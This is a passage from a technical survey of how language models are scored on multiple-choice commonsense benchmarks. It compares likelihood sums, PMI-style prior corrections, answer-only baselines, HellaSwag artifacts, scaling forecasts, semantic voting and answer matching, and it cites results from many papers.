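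Their closer look at one item is more convincing. When they changed "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM", its log probability after "The bar closed because" dropped from about −16 to about −20, making it about 55 times less probable. With the order reversed, "the bar closed" had a log probability of about −12 after either version. The wording can clearly distort the sum, but one item isn't enough to tell how often this changes the model's choice.

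### How much competition is possible

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tried to measure the competition itself. Ideally, an evaluator would add up the probabilities of all wordings of each answer, but nobody can list them all. The researchers therefore add up the probabilities of the options as written, which they call the probability mass on answer choices. Whatever is left over is an upper limit on the competition:

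competition ≤ 1 − probability mass on answer choices

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Their combined mass is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for all other texts. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for puddles would be 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still score higher. In general, competition can't change the choice if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

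This test rules out competition on almost no questions when the prompt contains only the question. Without solved examples, GPT-3 davinci, a base model of about 175 billion parameters, gave the options in CommonsenseQA an average of 0.19% of the probability. With eight examples, it gave them 12%, and the test ruled out competition on only about 7% of the questions. Competition didn't necessarily change the choice on the other 93%, since much of the remaining probability may go to texts that aren't answers.

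Competition can be ruled out far more often when the prompt lists the options. With lettered options and one solved example, Wiegreffe and colleagues ruled it out on 88% of the questions for davinci and on more than 99% for two tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. In this format the evaluator scores the letters, which receive nearly all the probability.

### More probability on the options, but not always more accuracy

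If competition were the main obstacle, models should become more accurate as they put more probability on the answer options. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the total probability on the options and the accuracy across three prompt formats, with zero to eight solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, the rank correlation between the two was −0.91 for OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, and −0.88 for curie, a smaller GPT-3. It was 0.86 for text-davinci-003 and 1.00 for FLAN-T5.

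The researchers note that FLAN-T5's training data included CommonsenseQA, so its perfect correlation there may partly reflect that training. However, the correlation was also 1.00 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, which they don't list among its training data.

Results for OPT 30B show how the negative correlations arise. Given only the question and no solved examples, the model gets 53.2% on CommonsenseQA while putting only 0.05% of its probability on the options. With lettered options and one solved example, it puts 97.3% of its probability on the options, but accuracy drops to 18.4%, about chance, because it has learned to answer with a letter but not to choose the right one.

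These correlations show that probability mass can't be used as a stand-in for accuracy, but they don't disprove surface form competition. The prompts that raised the mass also changed the task, since a model given lettered options has to connect each letter to its answer. A base model could gain accuracy from less competition and still lose more from the unfamiliar format.

Another experiment separated the effects of the question and the options. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the mass from zero to an average of 67% but raised accuracy by only 6 points. Adding the question raised the mass by another 3 points and accuracy by 12. A model mostly learns from the options which answers are allowed, and the question helps it choose between them.

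### When questions compete for an answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues also object to the correction itself. If the correction amounts to ranking options by p(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer, it replaces competition between wordings with competition between questions. All the questions an answer could belong to must share a total probability of 1, so an answer that fits many questions leaves little for each.

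Suppose the question is where someone would use a timer, and the options are "kitchen" and "darkroom". Suppose also that, under the model's probabilities, "kitchen" is the answer to 1,000 equally probable questions and "darkroom" to only 10, with this question on both lists. The probability of the question is then 0.001 given "kitchen" and 0.1 given "darkroom", so "darkroom" scores 100 times higher, although most people would say "kitchen".

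A little algebra shows where the correction goes too far. Let G be the set of all wordings that mean the same as option y, and let s be the share of G's probability that goes to y itself. With n for the neutral prompt, the prior-corrected score splits into two parts:

score(y) = [log p(G | x) − log p(G | n)] + [log s(y | x) − log s(y | n)]

If "whirlpool bath" gets the same share of the probability for baths with and without the question, the second bracket is zero and the rare wording no longer affects the score, as intended. But the first bracket also subtracts log p(G | n), which reflects how common baths are as an answer in general. An ideal correction for surface form competition would rank the options by log p(G | x) alone. Holtzman and colleagues' score can therefore help on tests with unusual wordings and still penalize an answer for being common.

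### When the correction helps and when it hurts

The results from Wiegreffe and colleagues for 500 CommonsenseQA questions, without solved examples, show how much depends on the prompt:

| Model | Question only: sum | Question only: corrected | Lettered options: sum | Lettered options: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 53.2% | 57.0% | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 58.2% | 63.6% | 34.4% | 17.8% |
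| FLAN-T5 XXL (tuned) | 68.0% | 75.2% | 87.2% | 69.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 62.8% | 66.6% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

When the prompt contains only the question, the correction raises accuracy by about 4 to 7 points for all four models, including the tuned ones. When the prompt also lists the options, the correction lowers accuracy for all four. So tuning matters mainly because it changes which prompt works best. The tuned models do much better when the prompt lists the options, and in that format the correction lowers FLAN-T5's accuracy by 18 points.

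The loss probably has two causes. First, once the options are in the prompt, a tuned model already puts nearly all its probability on them, which leaves little competition to correct. Second, the prior no longer measures anything useful. The researchers compute it after a short prompt such as "Answer:" that omits the options, so for lettered options it only reflects how often each letter follows that prompt. Subtracting it gives each letter a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the question is. A neutral prompt that included the options did even worse.

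They advise giving base models the question without the options and applying the correction, and showing tuned models a lettered list and leaving the scores alone. The pattern has exceptions. With two or four solved examples, the correction slightly lowered OPT 30B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA even when the options weren't listed. It hardly changed text-davinci-003's accuracy on OpenBookQA with lettered options. An early instruction-tuned GPT-3, davinci-instruct-beta, behaved more like the base model of the same size than like the stronger tuned models, so trying both prompts is safer than choosing one by whether a model is labeled base or tuned.

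### Subtracting only part of the prior

Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, derives the same subtraction from a different premise. When a neutral prompt replaces the question, a fair method should score all the options equally. A language model usually scores some higher than others, and subtracting each option's log probability given the neutral prompt removes this difference, whether it comes from rare wording, length or something else.

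But a model may rely less on such preferences when the question gives it more to go on. Kumar therefore multiplies the prior by a factor g between 0 and 1:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − g × log p(y | neutral prompt)

The factor g measures how similar the model's probabilities for the first answer token are after the question and after the neutral prompt. If they are identical, g is 1 and the whole prior is subtracted. If they don't overlap at all, g is 0 and the score is the plain sum. In the dog example, the sink scores highest when g is below about 0.38, and the swimming pool does above that. The tub never scores highest, because the swimming pool has a higher sum and a lower prior.

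On CommonsenseQA, the full correction raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) from 37.2% to 47.9%, and one version of the scaled correction raised it to 49.7%. On PIQA, the full correction lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 60.0%, while the scaled one left it nearly unchanged at 70.8%.

The plain sum and the scaled correction have nearly equal accuracy on PIQA, but they succeed on quite different questions. The right solution has the higher prior in 1,195 of the 1,838 questions. The plain sum gets 94% of these right but only 27% of the rest, while the scaled correction gets 81% and 52%. The scaled correction therefore gains many questions where the wrong solution has the higher prior, and loses about as many where the right one does. The full correction gets 54% and 71%, and loses more questions than it gains.

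Kumar also found that accuracy varies less with answer length under the scaled correction. When the shortest option in CommonsenseQA is right, the scaled correction selects it 39% of the time, compared with only 18% for the token average. When the longest option is right, the scaled correction selects it 50% of the time, compared with 25% for the plain sum.

An evaluator can also choose the neutral prompt and whether to use the correction at all. GPT-3's developers subtracted a prior on a few tests. Kumar objects that they used each task's development questions to choose those tests, which undermines the claim that the model had no help from the task. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, their version improved results on only 5 of 17 validation sets.

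### Newer corrections

*ANPMI* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) divides the gap between the log probabilities of the two top-ranked options for each question into a part from the prior and a part from PMI. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the prior contributed more than PMI on 72% of PIQA questions, 65% of HellaSwag, 45% of ARC-Challenge and 37% of ARC-Easy. The options themselves can therefore strongly influence the ranking, though the resulting choices were not necessarily wrong.

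They also changed the score. A probability can't exceed 1, so the most an option can gain from the question is −log p(y), and a rare option has more room to gain than a common one. To compensate, they divide by that maximum:

score(y) = [log p(y | x) − log p(y)] / [−log p(y)]

In the dog example, the scores become −0.33 for the sink, −0.07 for the tub and +0.32 for the swimming pool. The swimming pool still scores highest, but its lead over the tub is now 0.39 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

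In 2026, the researchers presented a revised version of the work, *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, and renamed the score Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ). To test it, they replaced one wrong option in each question with irrelevant text. When they used "Hello, everyone." and scored by the plain sum, Llama 3.1 chose the greeting on 93% of HellaSwag questions, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. When they divided by length, the model chose a longer greeting on 41% of ARC-Challenge questions. With NPSQ, it chose either greeting less than 0.2% of the time.

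This shows how easily a likelihood ranking can go wrong, but the test favors NPSQ. A greeting is common text that no question makes more probable, and subtracting the prior is meant to correct for that. Plain PMI might do equally well, but Cho and colleagues compared NPSQ only with the sum and the length-normalized sum. An irrelevant option that repeated unusual words from the question would be a harder test, because the question would make it much more probable.

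Their other results agree with the earlier findings on prompts. NPSQ was more accurate than the standard scores when the prompt left out the options and slightly less accurate when it listed them. On MMLU with the options hidden, choices driven mainly by the options' own probability were wrong about twice as often as they were right. With lettered options, such choices were more often right than wrong, so removing the influence of that probability lowered accuracy.

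The correction normally requires access to log probabilities. *PromptNCE* (2026) explores whether a model can estimate PMI through prompts alone, for example by asking it to identify a text's true partner among distractors. If the distractors are drawn in proportion to how common they are, the probability that a candidate is the true partner is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y), so ranking the candidates by this probability also ranks them by PMI. A benchmark's wrong options are not drawn that way, so an ordinary multiple-choice prompt doesn't automatically give PMI.

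The correction is still used for some tests of base models. *OLMES* applies it to CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt, because their options often contain unexpected wordings like "whirlpool bath". It scores ARC-Easy differently, so part of the gap between a model's ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge results comes from the change in scoring method.

Results from Qian and colleagues suggest caution in using the correction to track a model's progress during training. They compared set-ups that differed only in normalization. For their models of 2 billion parameters, the prior-corrected score won 66% of the comparisons on how far results stood above chance, but only 18% on how steadily results rose during training. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it won 17% of the comparisons on how far results stood above chance. Three models are too few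 to establish a trend with size, and the comparisons include probability-based measures as well as accuracy.

How often scoring rules choose the same option is a separate question from which rule is more accurate. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which uses a prior-corrected score to test how models relate concepts, reports that its three scoring rules chose the same option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time.

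## Scores obtained without the question

Likelihood ranking always takes in how probable an option is by itself. For an option of m tokens, the token average splits into two parts:

log p(y | x) / m = log p(y) / m + [log p(y | x) − log p(y)] / m

The first term on the right does not depend on the question, and the answer-only baseline ranks the options by that term alone. In one Social IQa item, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the model must choose a description of Tracy. The baseline compares "giving", "selfish" and "very generous" without showing the model anything about the trip. If the items in a test can't be answered without the question, this baseline should do no better than guessing.

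*How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) explored a baseline without the question on SWAG. Hoffmann and colleagues ran this baseline on four benchmarks with six models from the Gopher family, and point out that the GPT-3 and Gopher papers did not include it. For WinoGrande, the baseline omits everything before the filled blank.

### What the question adds

These are the results for the largest Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and no solved examples:

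| Test | Chance | Answer-only | With question | Gain over chance | Gain over answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | +54.1 | +22.1 |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | +30.5 | +7.3 |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | +16.9 | +13.9 |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | +21.1 | +20.3 |

Gopher beats chance by more on PIQA (30.5 points) than on WinoGrande (21.1), but it beats the no-question baseline by less on PIQA (7.3 points) than on WinoGrande (20.3). It achieves about three quarters of its margin over chance on PIQA without being given the goal, compared with 4% on WinoGrande.

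Subtracting the baseline puts PIQA at a slight disadvantage, because its high baseline leaves less to gain. A perfect model could add only 26.8 points on PIQA, and Gopher adds 27% of that. Gopher achieves 22% of the possible gain on Social IQa, 41% on WinoGrande and 51% on HellaSwag. By this measure, PIQA moves ahead of Social IQa but remains well behind WinoGrande.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the two scores, or else using the prior-corrected score, which already subtracts the option's own probability.

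### The baseline rises with model size

Larger models also get better at picking the answer without the question. This table compares the smallest model, with 44 million parameters, and the largest:

| Test | Rise with question | Rise in answer-only | Gap, smallest model | Gap, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +51.1 | +31.2 | 2.2 | 22.1 |
| PIQA | +17.9 | +13.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Social IQa | +8.2 | +0.8 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
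| WinoGrande | +19.8 | +2.3 | 2.8 | 20.3 |

About 60% of the growth in accuracy on HellaSwag, and more than 70% on PIQA, occurs even when the model is not shown the question. Most of the rise in ordinary PIQA scores therefore comes from better guessing among the solutions, and a chart of those scores would overstate progress in physical common sense. In the last step, from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters, PIQA accuracy rises by 3.1 points and the baseline without the question rises by 3.2, so seeing the goal helps the larger model no more than the smaller one, despite a 40-fold difference in size.

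### HellaSwag without its stories

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, ran all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions with and without the story, on ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only the opening words of the final sentence, where there were any. They ranked endings by the token average, and had the two largest models also choose from a numbered list. Some of their results:

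| Model | Method | With story | Without story | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Likelihood | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Likelihood | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Written choice | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Written choice | 86% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the story from HellaSwag items left 68% of choices unchanged on average. Replacing it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the story is not decisive in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag in its current form should not be used to measure common sense.

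The 68% somewhat overstates the case, because a model that is right 87% of the time with the story and 65% without it must be right both times on at least 52% of the questions, even if it reads every story closely. Repeated mistakes are better evidence. When Pythia gets a question wrong with the story, it picks the same wrong ending without the story about 72% of the time, which ordinary memorization of the answers wouldn't produce.

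The answer-only baseline also depends on the scoring method. OLMo 2 has nearly the same accuracy by both methods when it sees the story, but without the story it gets 65% by likelihood and 50% by written choice. Seeing the story therefore adds 22 points to its accuracy under likelihood scoring and 36 under written choice. An answer-only score from one method can't be compared with a full score from another.

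Chizhov and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the texts. It rated the correct ending nonsensical in 1.5% of questions and at least one wrong ending nonsensical in 84.5%. It found bad grammar in the correct ending in 6.1% of questions and in at least one wrong ending in 39.4%. In 21.1% of questions, it rated another ending just as good as the official one. Claude was given the official answer, which may have biased its ratings in favor of that ending.

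GoldenSwag is a filtered version of the benchmark with 1,525 questions. The filtering removed, among others, every question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the story. The smaller models scored below chance on GoldenSwag without the story, partly because those questions had been removed.

GoldenSwag still contains cues that a model can be trained to find. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. Its accuracy may have been higher on GoldenSwag because the filtering had also removed mislabeled and ambiguous questions, on which any classifier would do badly. These figures measure how well a fine-tuned classifier can separate right endings from wrong ones,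 but a model without that training may not use the same cues. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the same base model got 23% from the options alone when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning.

### Is it cheating to answer without the question?

An answer-only baseline gives the same credit for rejecting a wrong answer through common sense as for rejecting one because of broken grammar, which takes no knowledge of the world. One wrong ending in HellaSwag, shown in the paper by Zellers and colleagues, is an instruction to wait at most two seconds at a red light. Anyone who knows how traffic lights work can reject it without reading the passage. Common sense is also enough to reject PIQA's advice to blow into a tin can, since doing so would rarely help someone make anything.

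Subtracting the baseline may therefore remove some of what the benchmark is meant to measure. A fair estimate of Gopher's physical common sense on PIQA is probably between 7.3 and 30.5 points. Chizhov and colleagues would answer that a commonsense question should depend on how the ending fits the story, and that picking the most plausible fragment of text is a different task. This fairly describes what HellaSwag was built for, but the objection applies more to the test than to the model.

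Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, investigated the source of this success. They gave four open models the lettered options of ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the question, after a few solved examples in the same form. The models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset. Llama 2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag. To test for memorized answer letters, the researchers kept the question but made the options blank or identical, and accuracy fell to about the baseline. This rules out exact recall of the letter, but not every kind of leak from the test data into training.

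They also had the models judge each option as true or false by itself. If a model called k options true and the right one was among them, it earned 1/k of a point. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so they were apparently comparing options. But Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher on HellaSwag when they judged the endings one at a time, which fits the idea that many of the wrong endings are odd in themselves.

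A model may also work out the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 write a question to fit the options of an ARC item and then answer it. They examined 43 cases where the model picked the right option and its question was answerable. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original.

Newer models do this more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level test. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC when given only the options. They also read the written reasoning of three of the models. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time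 if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The study also did not test HellaSwag, where guessing a whole story from its endings is surely harder.

Results from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also suggest treating the two kinds of success separately. When models saw the full question, they were much more accurate on items they could also answer from the options alone than on other items. They were slightly less accurate on items the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts than on unflagged items.

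A model given the question may not use a shortcut even when one exists. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, their trained model was right 70% of the time from the second sentence alone and 91% with both. They then rewrote the context of 600 items so that the right label changed. The model given both sentences changed its answer to match 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% for the eighth. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that models sometimes rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and data.

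This defense works less well for likelihood ranking. A trained classifier can learn to ignore a cue, but likelihood ranking always includes the option's own probability in the score, as the formula above shows. The right answer scores highest only if the question's effect outweighs any advantage a wrong option gets from its own probability.

### When people disagree with the answer key

Some questions have a doubtful official answer even when the question is shown. Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) took 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA for *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. People rated every answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody saw more than one answer to the same question. In 22.4% of the questions from each test, the official answer did not have the highest average rating. One question was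 how Ash feels after redeeming themselves by retaking a failed test. "Proud" averaged 4.8 and "relieved" 4.2, but "proud" is not the official answer.

Many of these cases are close. On Social IQa, the official answers averaged 3.86 and the top-rated ones 3.98, with only five ratings per answer. But the researchers inspected the disputed questions and found that most were ambiguous or had answers that didn't fit the question. When other people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the key more than 87% of the time. Judging answers one at a time, as likelihood ranking does, therefore seems to reduce agreement with the key somewhat, even when people are the judges.

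Nine language models, shown all the options, averaged 53.8% on the disputed Social IQa questions and 84.1% on the rest. People scored 71.2% and 94.4%. So a model can lose points on Social IQa for choosing the answer most people would find most plausible.

### The forecast of 100 trillion parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people. They fitted a straight line to their six models' accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, and extended it to the human score. The table compares the line's prediction for a 70-billion-parameter model with the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, a base model from 2024 that *OLMES* tested with five solved examples. The prediction comes from refitting the line to the published accuracies.

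| Test | Human level | Parameters forecast | Line at 70 billion | Llama 3 70B | Scoring of Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95% | 1.4 trillion | 76% | 89.5% | Likelihood |
| PIQA | 95% | 102 trillion | 80% | 91.6% | Option letters |
| Social IQa | 84% | Over 10¹⁸ | 50% | 78.9% | Option letters |
| WinoGrande | 94% | Over 2,000 trillion | 68% | 84.1% | Likelihood |

Llama 3 70B has a quarter of Gopher's parameters. It scores below the human level on all four tests but far above the line on each. According to the line, a model would need more than 40 trillion parameters to match Llama 3 70B's WinoGrande score.

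Better models explain most of the error on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Llama 3 70B still gets 87.1% on HellaSwag, 11 points above the line, when scored by the token average, the rule used for Gopher. The solved examples can't explain much either, since adding ten raised Gopher's accuracy by only 0.1 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande comparison is slightly less exact because *OLMES* leaves the name out of the scored segment.

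On PIQA, by contrast, the average likelihood score of the 15 models in *OLMES* implies that Llama 3 70B gets about 84% by likelihood, so about 4 of its 12 points above the line come from the model and 8 from showing it both solutions. On Social IQa, both causes matter. Six of the models, including Llama 3 70B, did better with letters than by likelihood, and the same arithmetic puts their averages at 71% with letters and 62% by likelihood. Ten solved examples had also raised Gopher's score there by 5 points. The 9-point gap and Gopher's 5-point gain together account for about half of the 29-point error.

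The effect of the scoring method still depends on the model, because a lettered list of answers helps only a model that has learned to use one. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models in *OLMES* scored near chance when they answered by letter, but above chance when scored by the likelihood of each answer.

The forecast was wrong mainly because it was based on models that differed only in size. All six Gopher models were trained on the same dataset, so the fitted line couldn't account for better data or training methods. OLMo-7B-0424 is the same size as OLMo-7B but scores 73.6% on WinoGrande instead of 68.5%, both by likelihood. On the fitted line, that gain would require about eight times as many parameters.

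At least one small model has already passed a human level that was out of reach according to the forecast. Yi 9B, with 9 billion parameters, scored 87.0% on the Social IQa sample used by Palta and colleagues, above the 84% target and close to the 89.1% that people scored in the same study. However, the prompt included all the options and ten solved examples, and the sample had just over 100 questions. Leaked test questions could also have raised the scores of newer models, whereas Gopher's developers removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks.

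On HellaSwag, the gap between scores with and without the story has not grown as scores have risen. By the token average, OLMo 2 32B gets 87% with the story and 65% without it, and Qwen 2.5 32B gets 84% and 62%. Both gaps are 22 points, the same as Gopher's.

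## Sampling free answers and matching them to the options

Likelihood ranking scores each answer in the benchmark's words, even if the model would have phrased it differently. An evaluator can avoid this by hiding the options, letting the model write its own answers and checking which option they resemble most.

Some earlier systems also had a model write extra text, but they used it only as added context and still ranked the options by likelihood. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, had a language model write questions about each item and then answer them. For an item about how quickly two people found jobs, one answer was that the purpose of an internship is to help people find jobs. They added each answer to the item in turn and scored each option by its highest average log probability per token. With the best set-ups, accuracy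 on COPA's development questions rose from 53.0% to 66.0%, but on CommonsenseQA it fell from 37.2% to 32.4%. When people reviewed statements that had turned a wrong choice into a right one, they judged many of them unhelpful or even false, so the gains don't necessarily come from added knowledge.

*Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi, 2019) uses COMET to generate inferences about a situation, such as that someone who keeps his temper wants to avoid trouble. The system, which later work calls CGA, computes a prior-corrected score for each option given each inference and combines the results. It reaches 50.1% on Social IQa's development questions, compared with 42.5% for the best GPT-2 model. But COMET gets 48.7% by scoring the options without any inferences, so most of the gain comes from scoring them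 with a different model.

### Estimating the probability of a meaning

Niu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering*, instead have the model's free answers choose the option. Their system, SEQA, is an example of semantic voting. It approximates the ideal correction for surface form competition, which would score an option y for a question x by the total probability of all texts s that mean the same as y:

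score(y) = Σ p(s | x), over every s with the same meaning as y

Two texts seldom mean exactly the same thing, so SEQA counts every text, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the option. A sentence encoder, which is a model that turns a text into a vector, supplies the similarity. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, and the weight is:

w(s, y) = exp(cos(s, y) / T) / exp(1 / T) = exp((cos(s, y) − 1) / T)

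The temperature T controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. Niu and colleagues set it to 0.1, so a cosine of 1 gives a weight of 1, a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.14 and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.007. As T approaches zero, only exact matches count, and the score becomes the ideal sum again.

With these weights, the score is Σ w(s, y) p(s | x) over all possible texts. This equals the average weight of an answer drawn at random from the model, so SEQA draws 500 answers and averages their weights:

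score(y) ≈ [w(s₁, y) + … + w(s₅₀₀, y)] / 500

An answer with a probability of 0.02 should turn up about ten times in 500 draws, so the evaluator can estimate probabilities by counting instead of looking them up. The method would therefore work with commercial interfaces that return only text.

### The stranded driver

In one COPA item, a car runs out of gas and the question is what happened as a result. The right option is that the driver was stranded on the road, and the wrong one is that the driver picked up a hitchhiker. SEQA rewrites the question as the unfinished sentence "The car ran out of gas so" and has GPT-2 XL continue it. Niu and colleagues call the sampled answers voters, and list four of them with their weights:

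| Voter | Weight for "stranded" | Weight for "hitchhiker" |
|---|---|---|
| I had to park on a dead end road. | 0.161 | 0.008 |
| We picked up a hitchhiker … | 0.008 | 0.137 |
| We stopped at a gas station. | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| It was time to hit the road again. | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Sum | **0.200** | 0.166 |

If these were the only voters, the averages would be 0.050 and 0.042, and SEQA would choose the right option. At this temperature, weights of 0.161 and 0.008 correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.82 and 0.52, so a moderate difference in similarity produces a twentyfold difference in weight.

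Stopping at a gas station is a sensible answer after running out of gas, but it hardly affects the result because neither option mentions one. Hitting the road again makes no sense here, yet it adds slightly more to the right option's score than the gas station answer does, perhaps because it and the right option both mention a road.

### Accuracy before and after synonym replacement

Niu and colleagues compared SEQA with the token average and with a prior-corrected score divided by the number of tokens, using GPT-2 XL for all three. They then attacked each method with TextFooler, a program that replaces words in the right option with near-synonyms to make the method choose a wrong one. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

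| Test | Token average | Prior-corrected | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 73.6% → 4.6% | 74.6% → 16.2% | 79.4% → 59.0% |
| Story Cloze | 72.3% → 4.8% | 66.1% → 29.2% | 83.2% → 69.4% |
| Social IQa | 46.0% → 16.2% | 41.2% → 24.6% | 47.5% → 38.2% |
| Cosmos QA | 36.8% → 1.3% | 29.3% → 7.4% | 56.1% → 32.6% |

Before the attack, semantic voting has a clear lead only on Story Cloze and Cosmos QA. On COPA, it ties at 79.4% with RoBERTa when the evaluator scores the question's words given each option, and on Social IQa it ties at 47.5% with a version of Self-Talk. On COPA, Self-Talk (68.6%) and CGA (72.2%) score below the plain token average. The Cosmos QA results leave out every "None of the above" option, so they aren't comparable with scores on the full test.

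The attack on the token average succeeds on 94% of the COPA questions that the method had answered correctly. COPA's options have about five words each, and successful attacks change 17% of the words, so replacing one word is usually enough. Against semantic voting, the attack succeeds on 26% of the questions and changes 22% of the words.

These are worst-case figures, because TextFooler searches for the most damaging replacements and attacks only right answers. Niu and colleagues also ran a gentler test by translating options into Chinese, Spanish and Russian and back into English. For each question, they ranked 80 options, including four versions of the right answer. On COPA, the ranks of those four versions had an average standard deviation of 9.1 with the token average, 7.5 with the prior-corrected score and 4.1 with semantic voting. Ordinary rewording therefore also affects semantic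 voting less than it affects the other two methods, though the difference is smaller than under the attack.

Semantic voting is also less sensitive to answer length. The table divides the Cosmos QA questions by the length of the right answer.

| Method | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-corrected | 51.6% | 27.9% | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Semantic voting | 58.6% | 58.0% | 54.1% | 51.2% |

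Accuracy falls by 7.4 points from the shortest answers to the longest with semantic voting, and by 27.8 points with the prior-corrected score. The two methods are only 7 points apart on the shortest answers, so most of semantic voting's advantage on this test comes from longer ones. Niu and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the token average, the more accurate of the two likelihood methods on Cosmos QA.

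### The encoder's share of the score

The model under test writes the answers, but the encoder decides what they count toward. Niu and colleagues varied both on COPA:

| Encoder | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 56.6% | 59.6% | 61.2% |
| SentenceBERT base | 71.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| SentenceRoBERTa base | 72.4% | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| SentenceRoBERTa large | 74.2% | 75.2% | 79.4% |

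GPT-2 XL's accuracy ranges from 61.2% to 79.4% depending on the encoder, while replacing GPT-2 medium with XL adds only 5.2 points with the best encoder. The choice of encoder matters less if the crude word vectors are excluded, since the three sentence encoders differ by 4.6 points for GPT-2 XL. A semantic voting score still measures the generator and encoder together, so two generators are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same encoder for both.

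The formula for the weights matters less. At a temperature of 10, the method comes close to ranking options by their average similarity to the voters and still gets 75.6% on COPA.

Few of the sampled answers strongly support either option. On COPA, 93.5% of voters give the two options weights that differ by less than 0.05. Another 5.3% clearly favor the right option and 1.2% the wrong one (about 27 and 6 voters out of 500). The nearly neutral voters could still affect the result, because if all 468 of them favored the same option by 0.005, their combined effect would equal that of 15 voters like the one about the dead-end road.

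Many of these neutral voters are good answers. Crowd workers rated 40.8% of a sample of 125 voters as reasonable. At most 6.5% of voters strongly favor an option, so roughly a third of GPT-2's answers were reasonable but matched neither option. Semantic voting gives almost no credit for those answers. It therefore measures which of the two options the model's answers are closer to more often, and is a poor measure of how often those answers make sense.

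### Answer matching

Answer matching replaces the encoder with a second language model, called the matcher. The model under test is given only the question and writes one answer, and the matcher checks whether that answer agrees with the reference answer. Because this method doesn't use the wrong options, guessing almost never succeeds, whereas guessing between COPA's two options is right half the time.

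Chandak and colleagues tell the matcher to accept an answer only if it contains at least as much information as the reference. For example, "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but "dog" does not match the reference "Labrador". Numbers must agree to within 1%.

They measure how well different scoring methods agree with a trusted grader using Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

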